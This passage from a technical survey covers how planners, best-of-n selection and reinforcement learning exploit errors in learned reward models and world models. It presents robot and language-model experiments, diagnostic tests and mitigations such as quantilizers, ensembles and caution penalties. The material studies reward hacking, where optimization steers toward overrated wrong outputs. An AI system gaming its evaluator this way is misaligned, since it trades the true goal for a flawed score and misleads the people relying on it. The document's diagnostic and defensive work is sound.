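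where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors, and χ² = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)². This last quantity, the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights. If the planner divides the weight equally among the best k plans, √χ² is √(N/k − 1). For the single best of 256 plans, this is √255, or about 16, so the true gain could fall short of the estimate by 16 times the spread of the errors.

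The table shows the gain the planner can guarantee with 256 plans whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans sharing the weight | √χ² | Estimated gain | Guaranteed if σₑ = 0.1 | Guaranteed if σₑ = 0.2 | Guaranteed if σₑ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −5.2 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

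Picking the top plan gives the highest estimated gain but never the highest guarantee, and its guarantee is the lowest of the three when σₑ is 0.2 or 0.5. Drawing more plans makes this guarantee worse, because √(N − 1) grows much faster than the top score.

If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain. The same inequality limits the estimated gain to the standard deviation of the scores times √χ². If σₑ is at least as large as that standard deviation, the possible shortfall is at least as large as the estimated gain. The errors could then account for all the differences between scores, so the plans might all be equally good. The best guarantee is zero, which the planner gets by leaving the weights equal.

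The shortfall reaches this worst case only if the errors are exactly proportional to the extra weight each plan receives. For the best of 256 with σₑ = 0.1, that means one plan is overrated by 1.6 and the other 255 have no error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a standard result limits the shortfall to σₑ√(2 × KL), which is about 3.3σₑ for the best of 256. In the earlier example of 1,000 options with independent errors, the worst-case shortfall is 31.6, while the expected shortfall is 2.29.

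The earlier paper *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also uses the chi-squared divergence, in this case to limit the loss when a policy trains on a reward that has a known correlation with the true reward.

### How far the comparison with adversarial examples goes

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a network give a wrong output. For example, a classifier may label a photo of a cat as a truck after changes too small for people to notice. A planner that exploits its evaluator resembles an attacker in some ways. Both search for inputs that produce a particular output, and a gradient-descent planner uses the same basic procedure as many attacks. Good average accuracy on ordinary inputs offers little protection in either case. Training on known failures may also leave others in place, as the repeated attacks on KataGo showed.

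Unlike a planner, an attacker chooses an input because the network gets it wrong. A planner chooses the option with the lowest estimated cost, whether or not the estimate is accurate. The delivery robot took the marsh because the marsh had the lowest estimated cost, 9. If there had also been a paved road with a true and estimated cost of 8, the robot would have taken the road. Adding good options can therefore prevent a planner from exploiting the evaluator's errors, but it wouldn't stop an attacker.

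A planner is also limited to the options its search reaches. Kwa and colleagues used an attack method to search for text that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's ordinary output. But the chance of Llama writing that text was about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would not find it in practice. On the other hand, attackers often make only small changes to a normal input, while a planner may choose something completely unlike its evaluator's training data.

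Overrated options can become common enough for even a small search to find them. This can happen when another agent influences the options, as KataGo's opponent did, or when engineers train the model that proposes options to get high scores from the evaluator.

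## Testing whether a planner is exploiting its evaluator

Engineers can measure how much damage an evaluator's errors do by making the search stronger and checking what happens to the true results.

### A test procedure

The test needs a way to find out how good a plan really was. This can be a simulator, a set of problems with known answers, or a person who judges the outcome.

1. Choose starting situations that played no part in training, and run the system on them without any search. If the planner samples around a policy's plan, run the policy by itself.
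2. Run the planner at several search strengths, from very gentle to stronger than it will use in practice, and change nothing else.
3. Execute the chosen plans, and plot both the estimated and the true results against search strength.
4. Repeat the runs with a perfect scorer, which means letting the planner use the true reward in place of the evaluator.
5. Collect the planner's own proposals, and check how often the evaluator puts two of them in the right order.

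| True result as search gets stronger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rises with the evaluator | The search is helping, at least up to the strength tested |
| Falls with the evaluator but rises with the perfect scorer | The planner is exploiting the evaluator |
| Falls with both | The planner or the world model is at fault, perhaps along with the evaluator |

Because of the optimizer's curse, a gap between estimated and true results isn't proof of harm, so the comparison with no search matters more.

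### Harder search on five robot tasks

Bakshi and Bose ran all these comparisons on simulated robots in November 2026. Two of the robots have to run forward, HalfCheetah on two legs and Hopper on one. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window.

The evaluators were small networks that learned from comparisons of short clips. For the running robots, crowdworkers had compared 2,000 pairs, and their choices matched the true ranking 73% of the time for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a program imitated a fallible human and was right on 86–88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose themselves also compared clips of the drawer and plate tasks, without knowing which was better, and could answer "can't tell". Excluding those answers, 97.6% of the choices on the first 300 drawer pairs were correct.

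At every step, the planner, MPPI, took the plan of a *cloned policy*, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and added random noise to make 256 plans of 20 actions each. It used the simulator as the world model, so prediction errors couldn't affect the results. The temperature ranged from 3 (gentle search) to 0.01 (hard search).

The table gives the average true return, meaning the total true reward over a run. For the arm, it also gives the number of successful runs.

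| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Plain average of the noisy plans | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Evaluator, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Evaluator, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
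| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

Hard search with the learned evaluator did worse than the cloned policy in every column. The largest loss, 76%, came with the human labels on the drawer task, where the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it every time. In a recorded run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the synthetic labels, it raised its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data did not cover.

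With the perfect scorer, which uses the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy on HalfCheetah and the arm tasks, so the problem there was the learned evaluator. The cause is less clear on Hopper, where the return dropped even with the perfect scorer, from 575 with gentle search to 396 with hard search, because the robot often fell over after the end of the 20-step plan. Without this comparison, the whole decline on Hopper would have looked like exploitation.

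One version of CEM favours plans on which several evaluators disagree. Of all the planners, it made the best use of the perfect scorer, but it was also the most easily misled on the arm tasks. With the learned evaluators, it opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs and never completed the plate task.

Best-of-n over single actions failed in a similar way. With an evaluator trained on 500 comparisons, taking the highest-scored of 16 noisy actions gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for taking one noisy action at random. With 2,000 comparisons, best-of-n beat the random action at every n tested. More comparisons also made hard search with MPPI safe on the drawer task, but on the plate task hard search still had a return of only 319 with 2,000 comparisons.

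Hard search still lowered the return when the planner used a learned world model instead of the perfect one, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The drawer evaluator with 500 labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but it did little better than chance on the planner's own proposals. There, the correlation between its scores and the true returns was only 0.07, which means it ordered about 52% of pairs correctly if both follow a bell curve.

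The two tests compare very different things. The recorded clips ranged from nearly perfect runs to runs with so much random noise that the arm flailed, so many pairs were easy. The planner's proposals are all noisy versions of one plan from the same starting position, so the evaluator has to detect small differences among them.

An evaluator can also be more accurate on the planner's proposals than on recorded data. The Hopper evaluator's scores for individual moments in the recorded data had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward, but on the planner's proposals the correlation was 0.66. A developer who looked only at the recorded data would have rejected the better of the two.

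The correlation on proposals matters because it determines what the first bit of search achieves. For a single decision, Bakshi and Bose show that

true gain ≈ √2 × ρ × σ × d

when d is small. Here ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the proposals' true returns, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. At d = 0.5, a correlation of 0.66 gives a gain of about 0.47 standard deviations, and one of 0.07 gives about 0.05. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured one in eleven of thirteen settings. With stronger search, the returns roughly followed the curve that Gao and colleagues found for language models, rising with d and then falling. On the drawer with 500 labels and on the plate task, they fell from the start.

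Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan lowered its true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations on most tasks, and using the evaluator to select among the noisy plans recovered only part of this loss. The exception was opening the window, where noise lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0. Hard search therefore raised the return on that task from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many labels the evaluator had. Most of the situations in that task were unlike the training data even without search, so unfamiliar situations alone aren't enough to show that a planner is exploiting its evaluator.

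The human labels were the most accurate, and their evaluator scored 97% on held-out pairs, but they led to the worst results on the drawer task. The cause seems to be the 55 pairs out of 300 that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they dropped the 55 close pairs that the person couldn't distinguish, the drawer never opened, even with every remaining pair in its true order. Close pairs probably resemble the choices a planner has to make, and people tend to skip them. Human labels did better on the plate task, where the evaluator with 300 human labels reached 1,066 under hard search, compared with 499 for synthetic labels on the same pairs.

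The fifth step of the test should also cover the situations that hard search leads to. In every setting where the planner exploited the evaluator, except HalfCheetah, the evaluator ranked proposals less accurately in those situations than along the cloned policy's path.

Plotting the evaluator's estimates helps distinguish two kinds of failure. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the estimate of the executed run rose as the true return fell. Bakshi and Bose think this means the planner had found situations the evaluator overrates. On the plate task and with human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. They think the planner kept choosing plans that briefly looked good, then replanned before any of them produced the expected result.

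### Repairs for an exploited evaluator

Bakshi and Bose compared several repairs, all under hard search or with a temperature that the method sets itself:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
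| Chi-squared weights on the ensemble's average | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Chi-squared weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The *cautious ensemble* trains five evaluators on the same labels from different random starts, then rates each plan by their average score minus one standard deviation. This helped where the planner had been reaching situations that all five overrated by different amounts, but did little where they all made the same mistake. Across the settings, the evaluators' disagreement understated the true spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

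*Chi-squared weights* replace MPPI's exponential formula. Each plan's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and plans below the cutoff get zero weight. These weights give the best guarantee under the chi-squared bound on lost gain, but only if the temperature fits the size of the evaluator's errors.

The *calibrated rule* estimates that size from a small ranking test:

1. Take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and have someone rank each pair.
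2. Let c be the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order, and estimate the correlation as ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).
3. At each decision, estimate the spread of the errors as √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores.
4. Set the temperature so that, multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, it equals the estimated error spread. If ρ is zero or negative, don't search at all.

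If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule works out as follows:

| Pairs ordered correctly | Estimated correlation | Plans that get any weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | All of them, equally |
| 60% | 0.31 | Top 94% |
| 75% | 0.71 | Top 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | Top 20% |

Of the repairs, only the calibrated rule let the arm succeed in every run. With the human labels, the rule turned search off, so its return of 852 came from averaging the noisy plans. It kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task with synthetic labels and 86% on the plate task. That is much better than unprotected search, but removing the planner would have been better still on both tasks. The rule also limited search too much on the window task, where search helps.

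The 100 rankings in those tests came from the simulator's true returns. When one of the authors ranked the pairs instead, the rule treated the evaluator trained on that author's labels as reliable, and the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and the arm succeeded every time. Both people had called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left only the clear cases and made the evaluator look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first author's result to 10 of 10. No correction can reveal a mistake the evaluator learned from the person checking it, so someone who didn't label its training data should do the ranking.

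Labeling the planner's own runs helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained an evaluator on 250 labeled pairs from the original data, ran the planner with it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting runs. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. With the cautious ensemble added, hard search reached 975 and opened the drawer in all 10 runs, which beats the cloned policy. They tested this only on the drawer and with synthetic labels.

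These experiments all used simulations and small networks, usually with ten runs per setting, and only two people provided the human labels. The size of the losses may not generalize to larger evaluators, but it is easy to check any system for a mismatch between the evaluator's held-out accuracy and how well it ranks the planner's proposals.

### Executing the plan after every round of search

When the goal is a picture and the score is a distance in a world model's features, the planner may be exploiting errors in the world model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) proposes a test for this case. The test runs the planner once on each problem and executes its current plan after every round of the search, always from the same starting position. If an earlier plan solves the problem but the final plan fails, the search found a solution and then discarded it. The planner's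 *adversarial rate* is the share of problems solved after at least one round for which the final plan fails.

The clearest example is Wall, a task where an agent must go through a door into another room. The world model was DINO-WM, and the planner was CEM with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Across 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30. The search solved 122 of the problems at some point but later lost the solutions to 64 of them, an adversarial rate of 52%. With 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling throughout.

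Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the true cost. The share was 85% after 10 rounds but only 44% after 20, so by then CEM was choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, and seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The last two columns give the final success rate without and with a repair called the round-trip check:

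| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher (a jointed arm) | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
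| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The other six lost at most 8%. A small rate doesn't mean much, because a plan that stays near the success threshold has 30 chances to cross it by luck. On Cube with CEM, the adversarial rate was 16%, but the success rate fell only from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64, so it's worth looking at both rates.

Ordinary benchmark scores can hide the problem. On Wall, the standard evaluation stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. The same planner succeeded 88% of the time under those rules.

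### Why novelty scores failed

One common way to try to detect a bad plan before executing it is a *novelty score*, which flags a plan if its predicted future looks unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several novelty scores on problems that CEM had already solved once. They measured how often each score ranked a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, where guessing would give 0.5.

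| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of the other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these is reliable, because the planner searches for a predicted future that looks like the goal. The goal is an ordinary scene, so the predicted future looks ordinary whether or not it will happen. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as a real image would be.

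Keeping all actions within the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it slightly on Cube and on TwoRoom, another navigation task. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions had been out of range before this restriction. The bad plans there combined normal actions in ways that the model predicted wrongly.

### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check compares the planned actions with the predicted states. A small second network learns from the recorded data to infer which action led from one state to the next. During the search, it infers actions from the states that the world model predicts, and a plan gets a penalty if its actions don't match the inferred ones. For example, a plan gets a penalty if it includes a long move but the predicted states look like the result of a short one.

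These world models predict only one state for every five actions, so single actions are impossible to recover. Five steps of one unit and one step of five units can lead to the same place. The check therefore recovers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost perfectly but predicted the single actions no better than guessing their average would.

The planner then minimizes

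predicted cost + β × (σ_cost / σ_mismatch) × mismatch

where the mismatch is the average squared difference between the planned and recovered sums. The two standard deviations, taken over the current candidates, put both terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.5, and a bad one has a predicted cost of 2 and a mismatch of 4. If each unit of mismatch adds 1 to the cost, the totals are 3.5 and 6, so the planner picks the good plan. The check doesn't need to identify bad plans with certainty. It only has to penalize them by more than the world model underrates their cost.

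The check raised the success rate for all seven planners with a high adversarial rate, and five of the gains were statistically significant. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time in the main tests. On Wall with CEM, it did better than stopping the search at its best round (0.56) or penalizing plans on which five world models disagreed (0.61). On Cube, it raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 when the agent could plan again.

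The repair brought no significant gain for planners with a low adversarial rate, and it sometimes appeared to do harm. With JEPA-WM on a block-pushing task, for example, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The test should therefore come before the repair.

The high rate on Wall also led Tian and colleagues to find a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model had learned both, and its validation error looked normal. CEM exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions removed the contradiction, raising success to 0.82 and cutting the adversarial rate to 5%. The round-trip check had reached 0.76 success without anyone knowing about the fault.

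### When success and a particular failure rise together

Measuring only the success rate can miss exploitation. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of several, using a learned evaluator called Robometer that scores video of the attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When they trained with the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, an increase within the margin of error.

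The evaluator scored a successful run above one that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Both of the usual checks had looked fine. Success was rising, and a random successful run outscored a random failed one 85% of the time. The 85% figure was high because most failed runs got almost nowhere and were easy to score low.

We would expect this from the exponential weighting in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose 17% of runs succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% do nothing useful, and the evaluator scores them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Weighting each run by e^(score/0.5) changes the shares to 30%, 25% and 45%, so successful runs and wrong-drawer runs both become more common, while useless runs become less common.

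Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs no training. They compare the average score of each kind of outcome with that of the outcomes it could replace. If a kind of failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong cubes from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The drawer policies behaved the same way on a real arm, where wrong drawers rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

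These experiments concern training, not search at run time. But MPPI weights its plans by the same formula, so a planner that uses it could well have the same problem, and counting each kind of failure separately takes little work.

### Accuracy tests for reward models

Developers usually judge a language model's reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs, such as the widely used RewardBench. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether that accuracy predicts what happens under optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it.

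More accurate copies led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Some led to a clear decline in true quality under stronger selection, while others didn't. Scoring five answers to each question instead of two slightly improved the prediction of results.

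Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found a much weaker link for one common kind of test. They measured how badly 14 public reward models went wrong in best-of-n on mathematics problems, using up to 1,024 answers per problem. Their measure is the area between the reward model's curve and the true curve as n grows, divided by the area under the true curve. They then checked how much of the variation in this measure various accuracy tests could explain:

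| Accuracy test | Variation explained, two language models |
|---|---|
| One human-written solution against one wrong answer from GPT-4 (the RewardBench design) | 3%, 1% |
| One right answer against one wrong answer from a random model | 82%, 60% |
| One right answer against nine wrong ones from random models | 94%, 80% |
| Three right answers against three wrong ones, all from random models | 94%, 84% |

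In the last two rows, the reward model passes a problem only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one.

The RewardBench design fails partly because its pairs are too easy to tell apart. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word pieces), while those written by a language model averaged 407, so a reward model can score well by detecting style or length. Like the robot clips, these pairs don't resemble the choices a search has to make.

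Accuracy can still be useful, depending on which answers the test compares. Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing a test only because it predicts their measure well, since the tests that best predicted their measure were not the best at predicting the results of PPO.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, supports this. On most of its 1,865 questions, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Most of the questions come from real users and had not appeared in other tests. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and their scores closely track best-of-n results. The scores are worse at predicting results in reinforcement learning, where a reward model can do badly if it was built from a different model family than the language model being trained. The top scorer is therefore a reasonable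 first choice for best-of-n but not necessarily for training.

### Checking the top of the ranking

With 64 samples, about half of the answers that best-of-n selects come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues therefore propose a *tail-calibration* test, published in October 2026, that looks only there:

1. Draw 32 answers to each of several hundred questions, and check which are right.
2. Rank each question's answers by score. Subtract the accuracy of all 32 from the accuracy of the top four.
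3. If the difference is negative, use half of the questions to find the n that gives the highest accuracy, and make it the limit.
4. Use the other half to check that the limit really helps.

If 40% of all answers are right but only 35% of the top four are, the difference is −5 points, and choosing from the top four is worse than picking at random. Among the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the difference was negative for the six coding cases from the previous section. In those six, limiting n raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. The average gain across all 65 was 0.9 points, because most reward models didn't need a limit.

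The test almost perfectly identified the cases where a limit would help, scoring 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Plain ranking accuracy did about as well when Gui and colleagues measured it on the same answers, the ones the search was choosing from. It scored 0.972, and the difference is too small to be meaningful. Unlike plain accuracy, looking at the top-scoring answers also gives an idea of how large n can safely be. The spread of the scores alone gave no useful warning, so it is still necessary to check which answers are right.

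Developers need to repeat the test when they change the language model. On coding problems, the answers that one reward model scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and were more likely to run without a syntax error and to include documentation.

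The test also doesn't show what would happen in a larger search than the one it used. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000. A set of 32 answers includes such an answer only 0.3% of the time, so the test would almost certainly miss it, but a search over 10,000 answers would include one 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general. However well a reward model does with up to 32 answers, its results with more could still be no better than a random pick.

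## Limiting the damage from evaluator errors

When a test shows that a planner is exploiting its evaluator, engineers can weaken the search, make the scores more conservative, or keep plans close to the training data. Each option gives up some of the benefit of search, so it matters how much worse the plans become if the evaluator was right.

### Weaker search

The simplest way to limit the damage is to draw fewer candidates. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before selection, however badly the reward model overrates it.

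A sample with a small n is also less likely to include a good answer. Suppose an answer that outscores a share u of all answers has a true quality of u − u⁹⁹. Quality then rises with the score until the last few per cent, where it falls to zero. The highest-scoring of n answers has an average quality of n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99), which is 0.49 for n = 1, 0.82 for n = 10, 0.49 for n = 100 and 0.09 for n = 1,000.

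Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds the peak. It needs a sample of answers with both the reward model's scores and a trusted measure of quality, such as the judgement of a much larger model. It converts the scores to ranks and looks for the n at which quality stops rising:

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

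where Q(u) is the average true quality at rank u. In the example, the solution is √99, or about 10.

Average quality can have both a peak and a valley as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one or the other, whatever the true reward is. For example, if quality fell at high scores but recovered at the very highest, with Q(u) = u − u⁹⁹ + u⁹⁹⁹⁹, the average would be 0.82 at n = 10, 0.18 at 1,000 and 0.91 at 100,000. Their claim holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is close to the condition that Gui and colleagues use. Plotting the whole curve is therefore safer than trusting the first solution.

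*Soft best-of-n* draws as many answers as plain best-of-n, but picks each with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. MPPI uses the same formula for plans. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds 1/T, however many answers the system draws, whereas with plain best-of-n it can keep growing as the system draws more.

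In one test, Khalaf and colleagues had a language model write 60,000 answers to a single prompt and deliberately made the evaluator wrong about the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n at the best temperature gave a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on another model's preferences, and tuning avoided the decline there too. When a reward model was always at odds with true quality, the best setting was no selection. Aminian and colleagues tested answers to questions meant to provoke harmful replies. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the damage.

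### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the highest-ranked one. To draw from the top 10%, a system could write 100 answers, rank them and return one of the top ten at random.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 would be disastrous, and the evaluator scores every such answer above all the others. If the system writes 100 answers and returns one of the ten highest-scoring at random, it returns a disastrous answer at most 1% of the time, because a batch contains 0.1 disastrous answers on average and each has at most a one in ten chance of being returned. The limit is still 1% if the system writes 10,000 answers and picks from the top 1,000. Best-of-n, which always returns the highest-scoring answer, would return a disastrous one 9.5% of the time with 100 answers and 63% of the time with 1,000.

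If ordinary answers cause an average harm h, answers from the top share q cause at most h/q on average. This limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to measure, and requires no knowledge of the evaluator's errors. But it is useful only if the proposals cause little harm to begin with. If one ordinary answer in ten is disastrous, the top 10% could all be disastrous.

### A more cautious score

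Engineers can also leave the search unchanged and lower the scores they trust least. For example, they can train several reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, as in Bakshi and Bose's cautious ensemble. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, but a system that uses the lowest score picks the second.

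Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied such ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the same kind of artificial gold standard as Gao and colleagues. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because models trained on the same comparisons learn the same mistakes. If the labellers tended to prefer long answers, all the models will overrate long answers, and even the lowest score in the ensemble will be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from ensembles of models pretrained separately than from ensembles of models that differed only in their final training.

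*From Curiosity to Caution* takes a different approach, which needs only one reward model. It lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers:

1. Have the language model write ordinary answers to a set of training questions. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run the reward model on these answers and record its internal features at one layer.
3. Train a small second network to predict those features.
4. When choosing an answer, subtract a penalty proportional to the second network's prediction error.

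The second network predicts well on the kinds of answers it trained on and badly on others, so a large error suggests that the answer is also unlike those the reward model trained on. Reinforcement learning researchers had already used this kind of error as a reward, called curiosity, for agents that visited situations they couldn't predict. Because the paper uses the error as a penalty instead, it calls the penalty *caution*.

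The team tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model called OASST, sampling up to 512 answers per question. The second network trained only on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Accuracy, peak → at 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
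| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The caution penalty raised both peak and final accuracy on all three benchmarks. But on the two harder ones, accuracy was higher still when the system ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. On those two, the penalty seems to have helped mainly by offsetting the errors of a bad evaluator. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In the paper's example, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer didn't end in the required format.

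Larger versions of the second network predicted the features more accurately but detected unfamiliar answers less well, because they could predict the features of those answers too. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's also worked less well, with a final accuracy on GSM8K of at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test.

Novelty scores failed on Tian and colleagues' robot plans because the predictions for even the bad plans looked familiar. With a language model, the score applies to the answer itself, and overrated answers are often unusual, so a novelty penalty could catch some of them. But a search that adjusted the text to reduce the penalty might well find answers that look familiar and are still wrong.

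### Plans kept near familiar data

A planner with a learned world model has a further problem, because the model's predictions are least reliable for actions unlike those in its training data. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as effectively "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". (A forward model is a world model.)

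In one simulation, the planner had to raise a chemical reactor's production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour by adjusting three valves. The world model had trained on about half a million steps of normal operation. With no penalty, a gradient-descent planner changed the valves abruptly, the real outcome was far from the predicted one, and the pressure exceeded its limit.

Their remedy uses a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to remove noise from examples. It trains on short stretches of the same recorded data as the world model. Given a familiar stretch of a plan, it changes little, but it changes an unfamiliar one a lot. The planner then maximizes

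predicted reward − α × Σ (size of the change)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the reactor reached its new production rate in about ten hours, much faster than with the original hand-designed controllers, and stayed close to the prediction.

The penalty also helped a simulated HalfCheetah run. The world models in this test were already ensembles that had trained for 300 episodes.

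| Planner | Average return without penalty | Average return with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Gradient descent | Failed | 12,796 |

The gain for the cross-entropy method is less certain than it looks, because returns varied by about 3,000 between runs and each planner was run only 15 times. The effect on gradient descent is much clearer. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the world model was accurate enough that the penalty made little difference.

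When Boney and colleagues used the penalty throughout training, the robot learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. A competing method without the penalty eventually did better. The penalty had discouraged the robot from trying unfamiliar movements, including those that would have improved its world model. This drawback matters less for a system that no longer learns from its own experience.

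Other planners use several trained world models and penalize plans on which the models' predictions differ. As with reward models, this penalty misses any mistake that all the models share. On Tian and colleagues' Wall task, such a penalty helped less than their round-trip check.

### The dispute over best-of-n

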